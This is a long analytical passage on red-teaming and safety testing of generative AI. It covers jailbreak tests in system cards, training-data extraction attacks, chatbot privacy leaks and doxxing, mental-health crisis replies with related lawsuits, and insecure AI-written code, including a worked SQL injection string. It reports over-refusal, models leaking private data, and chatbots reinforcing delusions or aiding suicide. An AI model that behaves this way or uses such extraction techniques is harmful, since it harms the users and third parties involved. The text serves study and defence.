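Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined recent industry exercises and the research literature. They argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them much. But they accepted that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, and they offered a list of questions to help people plan and judge future exercises.

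Ganguli and colleagues had already asked in 2022 who should do the red-teaming and what should count as a success. They also warned that most organisations have strong reasons not to publish embarrassing results. Outsiders who hear only that a company has red-teamed its model therefore can't tell whether it ran a serious search. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* objects that current efforts focus too narrowly on technical faults in models, and treats red-teaming as only a small part of the tools developers need.

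Practitioners reply that red-teaming finds faults that developers can fix. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on work at Microsoft and acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about the practice. It argues that red-teamers should imitate real attacks on whole products, because safety benchmarks usually test a model on its own.

The studies from 2022 support this reply. Perez and colleagues found 546 copies of one of the chatbot's offensive jokes in its training data, which developers could delete before training the next version. Anthropic used its workers' attacks to train a preference model, and the chatbots that used this model were the hardest to attack.

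SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release. It found that an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening when the external safety filters were switched off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

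The search improved the model's own defences, although versions with the full set of safeguards already refused these requests. A perfect score on the same test after the repair is weaker evidence of how the model handles other dangerous requests, because OpenAI knew by then what the test had found. The charge that such testing is theatre would be fair if a company used a perfect score to claim that its model was safe in general.

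### Harmful-reply rates in system cards

Developers publish many of their red-teaming results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. These often report the percentage of replies that were safe, but the test prompts are usually much harder than ordinary requests. OpenAI based the main tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on real conversations in which its existing models had not responded ideally, and it switched off the outer safeguards that protect users of the finished product. The card therefore warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

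One of OpenAI's two tests of jailbreak resistance used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models naturally do badly on the prompts, so comparing them with a new model can exaggerate the new model's progress. To check whether GPT-6 Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training.

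OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives one such comparison for cybersecurity, in which GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The precision of such a figure depends on the number of prompts. With 200 independent prompts, the margin of error on 91.5% would be about 4 percentage points, and with 2,000 it would be just over 1.

In the other jailbreak test, attackers held a conversation with the model and changed tactics in response to its answers. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the score depends on n, as it does with the 25 continuations in RealToxicityPrompts. A model that resists each of 100 independent attempts with 99% probability would pass only 37% of the time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than the company's earlier models.

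Anthropic also separates single requests from longer conversations. In Anthropic's July 2026 results, Claude Opus 5 did well on single requests but sometimes gave too much detail in longer conversations. Anthropic reported that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The table summarises the results for these two models, both older than the current Claude 5.2 models, and for GPT-6 Astra.

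| Model | Single harmful requests | Longer conversations | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | High rate of harmless replies | In line with Opus 4.8 | Among the lowest of recent models |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Somewhat worse than recent Claude models | About as good as Mythos 5 | Rare |
| GPT-6 Astra | More refusals of cyber jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol | Better than earlier OpenAI models | Less common than for GPT-5.6 |

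These comparisons can't rank the two companies, because each uses its own prompts and judges. Newer models also don't always do better. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported a fall in jailbreak resistance, and OpenAI responded by adjusting what the model would refuse in high-risk areas.

Some of OpenAI's other tests come closer to measuring how often misbehaviour occurs in ordinary use. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding assistant, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-5.6* system card also has a section on using simulated deployment to forecast changes in disallowed content. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning to its alignment results that "the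 absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refused everything would never give a harmful reply, so system cards also report how often a model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal). The over-refusal and harmful-reply rates depend equally on which requests the testers choose.

When Claude Fable 5's safety filters flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long and complex work. Another evaluator, Vals AI, found that it refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

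These figures are compatible if few ordinary sessions involve biology or cybersecurity. A biologist could run into the filters often while the average user rarely did. Anthropic has since reduced the number of false alarms, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the later system card.

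## Private data in chatbot replies

Red-teamers also search chatbots' replies for private information, such as phone numbers and home addresses. A model may have memorised these details during training, or it may be repeating them from its current context, which includes the user's messages, uploaded files and results from connected tools such as web search. A company can also expose conversations through a fault in the product around the model, rather than through the model's replies.

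Product faults can expose a lot of data at once. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that Cybernews, a security news site, found an unprotected storage folder belonging to the AI platform 302.ai. The folder held more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, although nobody confirmed any malicious access. Genbeta's *Investigadores españoles demuestran que ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude y otras IA filtran datos* (2026) reports that Spanish researchers found assistants passing chat data to advertisers. Tests of a model's replies would miss both problems, as well as secrets that escape through faulty software.

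### How a model memorises text

During training, a language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its loss on the text is the sum of −ln(p) over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss. A model could reach the lowest possible loss by storing its entire training set, but it has too little capacity for that and mostly learns general patterns. Nobody can work out the digits of a phone number from the words before them, so patterns don't help much, and the model has to store the digits to predict them well.

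*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2 had stored some passages from its training data. Many researchers used to think that large models stored very little. GPT-2's loss was only about 10% lower on its training data than on new text, which suggested that it had learned patterns rather than particular passages. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, selected 1,800 that seemed likely to contain copied text and searched for them online. OpenAI then helped them check the samples against the training data.

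The researchers confirmed 604 memorised passages. Of these, 46 named individual people outside news stories and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. The 604 passages are 0.1% of all the samples, but the true share is probably higher because they inspected so few samples.

GPT-2 had learned from public web pages, so these details had already been public. Some had since disappeared from their original pages, but the model could still reproduce them. It also combined memorised facts wrongly. In one sample, GPT-2 described a real 2013 murder and named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting as the killer.

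### Repetition, model size and context

One web page in GPT-2's training data repeated some links many times, which let Carlini and colleagues test the effect of repetition. The largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times on the page. A version about a quarter of the size reproduced half of those links, and the smallest version reproduced none.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured these effects more systematically. They gave GPT-Neo, a family of open models, the beginnings of passages from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages completed by about 19 percentage points. GPT-2, which was trained on different data, completed only 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar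 size. Most of GPT-Neo's correct completions were therefore memorised rather than guessed.

Longer prompts also increased the share of passages completed. The biggest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. These percentages come from a sample with extra repeated text, so they don't measure how much of the whole training set the model had memorised, which the researchers estimated at 1% or more.

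A longer prompt can help extract memorized text because it rules out other continuations. GPT-2 gave 25 correct digits of pi after the prompt "3.14159", but 799 after "pi is 3.14159". An outsider who doesn't know the text around a phone number may therefore never find it, but a privacy tester can miss it for the same reason.

*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that a passage's frequency relative to the size of the training set matters, as does the point in training when it appears. Near-copies also count as repetition. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists rare or unique text as another risk factor. This is compatible with the effect of repetition, because a string can be rare on the web and still appear dozens of times on a single page.

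### Leak tests on DeepMind's chatbot

Perez and colleagues also checked whether their Gopher chatbot leaked training data. Among its replies to half a million general questions, 1,709 contained at least 13 consecutive words from that data, or about one in 290. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, but in 821 of these replies the copied words appeared only once in the training data.

The researchers then generated 100,000 questions for each of several kinds of personal detail. The table leaves out home addresses, which the previous section covered.

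| Detail requested | Replies containing one | Different ones | Also in training data | In training data exactly once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 | 72 |
| Email address | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 | 130 |
| US Social Security number | 1,006 | 825 | 32 | Not given |

Of the 32 Social Security numbers, 31 were apparently fake, such as 123-45-6789, and one may have been real. About 200 of the phone numbers in the training data were helplines. The chatbot sometimes gave these correctly, but it almost always used less common numbers in the wrong context. For example, it gave a hospital's number as its own.

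Most of the phone numbers did not appear in the training data. An invented number can still belong to someone, who may then get calls from strangers even though the model leaked nothing.

### ChatGPT and hidden memorisation

ChatGPT at first seemed to leak much less training data than other models. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues generated 50 million tokens with the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They found that 0.02% of the tokens belonged to sequences of 50 or more tokens that matched text in a large collection of web data, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model that was not trained for conversation.

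Researchers spent $200 on unusual prompts that made ChatGPT reproduce more than 10,000 different passages of its training text. They examined 15,000 outputs and found memorised personal information in 16.9% of them. This rate applies to a deliberate attack, not ordinary use. The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing. The same attack did not work on the other production models they tried.

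The researchers also tested whether a standard privacy check would have found the problem. They took 1,000 passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced, gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% exactly, while the related model without conversation training completed 75%. Conversation training had made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it. A developer who tested only the finished chatbot with this check could easily have concluded that it had memorised very little.

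### Probabilistic extraction

Standard tests for memorisation give the model the start of a training passage and check whether a single continuation matches the rest. They use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) instead measure how likely the exact passage is to appear at least once in n random samples. If its probability is q in each sample, this likelihood is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

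To reach a chance of at least p, an attacker needs n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q) samples. The table uses both formulas.

| Probability per sample | Chance within 10 samples | Chance within 1,000 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.162 | 83% | Nearly 100% | 17 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001% | 0.1% | About 3 million |

The top row comes from a real passage that Pythia, an open research model, had memorised. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, reproduced the first 36 tokens correctly but got the rest wrong because the next correct token was only the second most likely. A test using greedy decoding would therefore have recorded no leak. With random sampling, the model produced the whole 50-token passage 16.2% of the time, so a user would need about six attempts on average to get it.

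Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the risk from a single reply. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding always reproduces the passage, but a random sample does so only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Hayes and colleagues, though, found less extractable text with greedy decoding than with their own method across the models they tested, even for modest numbers of samples.

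A tester can calculate q, the probability that a given prompt elicits a known passage, without generating thousands of samples. The model processes the prompt and passage once, and the tester multiplies the probabilities it assigns to the passage's tokens. A different prompt could give a much higher q. Outsiders often can't use this method on commercial chatbots, because companies don't always provide token probabilities.

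The acceptable number of samples depends on the information. An attacker who wants a credit card number can check each candidate elsewhere, so one success among thousands of attempts may be enough. Developers can limit how many queries a user sends, but this works less well against an attacker with many accounts.

### Measurements on production models

Commercial models still reproduced long passages of training text in 2025. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models first. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Most of the experiments with 11 copyrighted books recovered 10%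 or less.

These results don't show how often current chatbots leak personal data. The models tested are several generations old, and passages from famous books appear many times on the web, while a private person's phone number may appear only once.

The risk may be greater when companies fine-tune a model, or train it further, on their own records. *TRAP* (2026) notes that fine-tuned models leak personal information at higher rates, and it describes an audit of medical imaging models as an example of uneven risk. An attacker trying to tell whether a patient's records had been in the training data did barely better than chance on average, but could tell almost perfectly for some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

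Chat logs are another source of private training data. Many AI companies say they use customers' conversations to improve their models, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026).

### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab built the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, also called Iruda, from private messages. The chatbot played a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users within a month of its release. In January 2021 it caused a scandal with abusive remarks about minorities. It also gave out the names, addresses and bank account numbers of people who had used another of the company's apps, Kim (2021) reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*.

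Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes how Scatter Lab trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. Those people had submitted their conversations on KakaoTalk, a messaging service, to get dating advice. The chatbot Lee Luda then chose its replies from a database of 100 million real messages written by women in their twenties. It could disclose private details without memorising anything, because each reply was a message that somebody had sent.

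In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had committed eight violations of the country's privacy law. The apps' terms had mentioned "new service development", but the commission ruled that this was not explicit consent for building a chatbot. It also objected that the company had published 1,431 messages on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The messages included 22 first names and 34 locations.

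The commission ordered changes and fined the company 55.5 million won, with a further penalty of 47.8 million won, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The total was about $92,900, or roughly 15 cents for each person whose messages the company had used. Users also brought a class action, which a Seoul court decided in June 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

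### Addresses and phone numbers from recent chatbots

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave out the home addresses of private individuals in late 2025, according to Harrison Dupré's article for the news site Futurism, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*. Reporters entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures, with prompts as short as a name and the word "address". Grok gave ten correct current home addresses, seven outdated ones and four workplace addresses, and refused only once, according to Bitdefender's *Privacy concerns raised*. It often added unrequested details, such as the names and addresses of relatives.

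In *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman (2026) connects these disclosures to data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. If Grok found the addresses through a search, we can learn little about memorisation from this case. Grok gave a correct current address for nearly a third of the names, so these outputs weren't rare. As with insecure code, only the worst consequences, such as a stalker arriving at someone's home, are rare.

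Chatbots have caused less dramatic problems by giving out wrong phone numbers. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a man whose number Gemini and ChatGPT gave out as the contact for businesses such as cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies. He received at least eight calls or messages between August and October 2026. Gizmodo (2026) reports that a software developer in Israel had a similar experience with Gemini. Such a number could come from memorised text, a web search or chance, and the person who gets the calls usually can't tell which.

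Gizmodo also points out that people once found it normal for a phone book to list their names, numbers and addresses, which is a fair objection to treating every published phone number as a secret. But people often share details for one purpose and can be harmed when those details appear in another setting. Carlini and colleagues gave the example of a person who had posted contact details for a software project, which GPT-2 then reproduced out of context. Chatbots can also direct a clinic's customers to a stranger's phone number, which phone books didn't do.

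### Defences and their costs

Deduplication, or removing repeated text from the training data, is a sensible first step, but its benefits can be small. GPT-2's developers had removed duplicate documents, but this left links that were repeated within one page. Nasr and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger Pythia model, each trained with and without deduplication. For the smaller model, deduplication reduced the estimated number of memorised sequences by about 5%, but the share of output tokens that belonged to memorised text rose from 0.45% to 0.58%. For the larger model, the estimated number hardly changed. Finer deduplication could work better, although it takes more computing power and may still miss near-copies.

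Developers can also remove names, addresses and identification numbers before training. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* notes that this reduces leakage but doesn't necessarily end it. A description of an unusual illness or job can identify someone without any of these details.

Output filters check a reply before the user sees it. Perez and colleagues suggested blocking phone numbers that are rare in the training data and generating a new reply when the old one copies training text without citing it. A simpler filter that blocked all phone numbers would also block suicide helpline numbers. Filters that look for standard formats can miss an email address with "at" and "dot" written as words. Comparing replies with the training data requires a very large index; the one Nasr and colleagues built for 9 terabytes of text took up 45 terabytes.

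In its basic form, differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 1 and a model trained without Anna's record would output her phone number once in a billion replies by chance, training on her record could raise that probability to at most about 2.7 in a billion. Developers usually get a slightly weaker version of this guarantee by limiting how much each record can change the model and adding random noise during training.

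The guarantee weakens quickly when information is repeated. If Anna's number appears in 33 records, the limit becomes e³³, or about 200 trillion times the original probability, which offers no protection. Developers could treat all of one person's data as a single record, but they rarely know which web pages mention the same person. Grouping data by person is easier with chat logs or medical files, where each record belongs to a known user or patient.

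The noise also makes training slower and models less accurate, especially on unusual material. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2020 that, for these reasons, leading language models were not trained with differential privacy. A model might learn subjects such as rare diseases and less common dialects less well, so the people who need the most protection could also get worse service.

None of these training methods would have stopped Lee Luda from sending out real messages from its database, and they can't stop a chatbot from repeating an address it finds online. To prevent the latter, developers have to restrict what the chatbot can retrieve or train it to refuse requests for private people's addresses. Refusals can also turn away people with legitimate reasons, because someone looking for a lost relative may send the same request as a stalker.

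## Chatbot replies to people in crisis

People in a mental health crisis are a tiny share of chatbot users, but a bad reply can harm them far more than it would harm most others. A chatbot might support a delusion, help someone prepare for suicide or miss a warning sign that a friend would have noticed.

### The number of users in crisis

About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (abnormally high energy and mood). The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these shares into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than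 a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

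Some users belong to more than one group. The last column assumes that the shares have not changed since October 2025. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still relied on the 2025 data for its estimate that more than a million weekly users discuss suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT received 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, so about 9 million a week would contain such signs. A random sample of 10,000 messages would include only about five.

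These estimates depend on an automatic detector, and OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change them significantly. Suppose that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and that a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag 0.22% of all users, and nearly half of those flags would be false.

The figures measure users' distress, not how often replies are harmful. If one in 100 replies to those 9 million messages were harmful, there would be 90,000 harmful replies a week; at one in 10,000, there would be 900. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update had reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not give the rate before or after.

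### OpenAI's own tests

Because these conversations are rare, OpenAI also tests its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each type of problem. As with the GPT-6 Astra tests, failure rates on these tests don't apply to ordinary use. An automatic grader checks whether the model behaves as OpenAI wants, for example by directing suicidal users to a helpline such as 988 in the US. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared the updated model's replies with those of an older model, GPT-4o.

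| Type of conversation | GPT-5, August 2025: replies that met the standard | GPT-5, October 2025: replies that met the standard | Clinicians' view: fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests in the second and third rows from cases that its existing models had not handled well, so the large gains there may be exaggerated. The clinicians reported smaller gains, but relative to a different older model. They agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies. For comparison, two clinicians who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree on 68%.

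The addendum also reports that the share of replies with no forbidden content rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for self-harm intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for self-harm instructions. The updated model still produced forbidden content for about one in nine of the difficult prompts about instructions.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that safeguards could break down in long conversations and that classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. Two months later, the company estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. It tested the next version, GPT-5.1, on very long conversations that already contained bad replies from earlier models, to see whether the new model would continue in the same way.

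A warning sign can also appear in one conversation and a dangerous request in another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. With these notes, safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations improved by 39%. Other changes improved them by 50% in long single conversations. OpenAI gave only relative gains, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

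By July 2026 OpenAI was also testing GPT-5.6 with simulated users who try to draw out bad replies over a conversation. In an August update, OpenAI added its first dedicated tests for users under 18.

### Independent tests

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that outside researchers at Mpathic tested six major chatbot models with benchmarks designed by clinicians. The models responded safely to most direct statements about suicide, but often missed risk that was subtle or developed slowly.

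Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit, reached a similar conclusion from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with dozens of models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but most would still help with a farewell note or suicide-related fiction when the user's distress should have been clear. Some replies urged the user to seek support but also supplied the harmful material, so a judge that only looked for a helpline number would have passed them.

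A chatbot's reply to someone in crisis can depend heavily on the model. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London wrote a 116-turn conversation for an invented user called Lee, whose curiosity about whether the world is a simulation turns into a delusion. When Lee described suicide as a form of transcendence, xAI's Grok encouraged the idea, while Claude and GPT-5.2 recognised the danger, according to IBTimes UK. The comparison used one persona, so it shows that a severe failure is possible but not how often it happens. Chatbots sold for mental health support aren't necessarily safer. An August 2025 study of 24 such chatbots and five general-purpose models found that the specialised ones fell short in their replies to suicidal messages, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026).

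*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead of invented ones. It gave each model 589 histories from 18 people and measured whether the model's next replies encouraged delusions. Longer histories led to substantially more harmful replies, and newer or larger models were not consistently better. The two tests' different starting points may explain why these results seem to contradict Transluce's. In *DelusionEval*, the model continues a real delusional conversation and may imitate the many earlier chatbot replies in it, which makes the test closer to OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.1. Eighteen people are also too few to represent everyone who has such conversations.

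Products for teenagers have also had poor results. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026 and found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The same week, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report on a feature meant to notify parents when a child may be in danger.

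### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods, including the one he used, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). They say in their complaint that ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist". They also allege that OpenAI had the technology to stop such conversations and used it to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Their claims include negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, which can make a company responsible for a defective product even if it was not careless.

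*He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Fortune (2025) described the case as the first to link a chatbot to a homicide.

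In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over the suicide of her 24-year-old daughter, who had used GPT-4o, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI sued over chatbot's alleged role in young woman's suicide* (2026). Florida's attorney general sued the same month, and eight more states sued on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states allege that OpenAI made false claims about safety while ChatGPT assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it, encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent.

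Private plaintiffs filed further suits that week. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI's October update. According to his lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), his family's complaint alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The complaint also alleges that when he asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of conversations with ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis, from which they are recovering.

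OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company describes the suits as "complex and nuanced cases with many factors and circumstances" that the first filings often leave out. In court it has argued that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would protect the company from product liability law.

The main rulings so far concern procedure, and none establishes that ChatGPT caused a death. Under San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), one judge handles the California cases together. The group began with 12 cases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on December 1, 2026, but that count comes from one local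 outlet. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Soelberg's estate has a separate federal suit, which OpenAI asked the court to dismiss because it overlapped with the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths. The court in an earlier case against Character Technologies, another chatbot company, might have addressed some of the same questions, but the parties settled first, according to Mondaq.

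### Harm that builds over a conversation

Testing single replies would miss much of what these complaints describe. A request for a farewell letter may be harmless from a novelist but alarming from someone who described suicidal thoughts an hour earlier. The judge needs the earlier messages to distinguish the two, and these are sometimes in another chat. A chatbot might also agree with a delusion slightly more in each of 100 replies, none of which breaks a rule by itself. Because one bad reply can make the next more likely, multiplying single-reply failure rates doesn't give the failure rate for a whole conversation.

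Confiding in a chatbot may sometimes be harmful even when its replies are good. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Even if every reply was kind and urged her to get help, having somewhere private to talk may have made it easier to hide her condition from people who could have intervened. But she might have told nobody even without ChatGPT.

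It is hard to prove that a chatbot's replies caused a suicide. Among a million people who discuss suicide plans with a chatbot, some will die by suicide whatever it replies, and their chat logs will contain disturbing conversations. The logs don't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, and researchers can't run an experiment that deliberately exposes suicidal people to bad replies. Logs can still be strong evidence in a particular case, especially if the chatbot supplied a method or discouraged someone from seeking help.

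### Possible benefits

Lawsuits reveal cases that ended badly, because somebody whom a chatbot talked out of suicide has no reason to sue. Many people with mental health problems turn to chatbots for support. eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites a 2025 survey of 499 US adults who had ongoing mental health conditions and had used language models. Nearly half had used them for mental health support, and of those, 90% gave easy access as a reason and 70% gave low cost. This suggests that a chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide would turn away some people with few alternatives, though it doesn't show that chatbots help them.

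A chatbot could reduce the total number of suicides and still contribute to some. If it prevented 30 suicides among a million users in crisis and contributed to 10 others, there would be 20 fewer deaths overall, but the 10 deaths would still be serious failures that the developer should try to prevent. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect. Newer models perform better in simulated crises, so some benefit is plausible, but simulations can't show whether real people get better.

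Developers can also try to connect users with other people, which suicide prevention experts consider critical. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets ChatGPT notify someone the user has chosen. NPR reports that the feature may be difficult to set up during a crisis, when people need it most.

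## Security tests of AI-written code

Insecure code is much easier to find than most of the failures described so far, and researchers have been measuring it since 2021, when GitHub introduced Copilot, a tool that completes code as a programmer types. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs, each with an opportunity to introduce one of 18 weaknesses from the CWE list. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot generated were vulnerable, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code.

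Pearce and colleagues looked for flaws with an automatic code scanner and by hand. They sampled about 19 programs per scenario, so the 40% figure is an average over many programs. It applies only to scenarios the researchers chose for being risky.

### How SQL injection works

One of the best-known weaknesses is SQL injection. Many websites store their data in a database and retrieve it with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose that a page looks up a user by a name that the visitor types in. A Python program could build the command by joining pieces of text:

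```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

If the visitor types Anna, the database returns Anna's record. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead, the database receives this command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the name, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since '1'='1' is always true, it returns every user's record. The safe version sends the command and the name separately:

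```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The database now treats everything the visitor types as a name, so the attack matches no user. Both versions return the same record for Anna. A programmer who only checks that the page works won't notice the difference, and an automated test won't detect it unless it includes an attack.

### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Newer tests examine coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. They took 115 from public CVE entries, and security experts based the other 35 on flaws in their own companies' Java code. For each vulnerability, the researchers removed sections of three different sizes around the flaw and asked agents to write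 the missing code, which gave 450 tasks.

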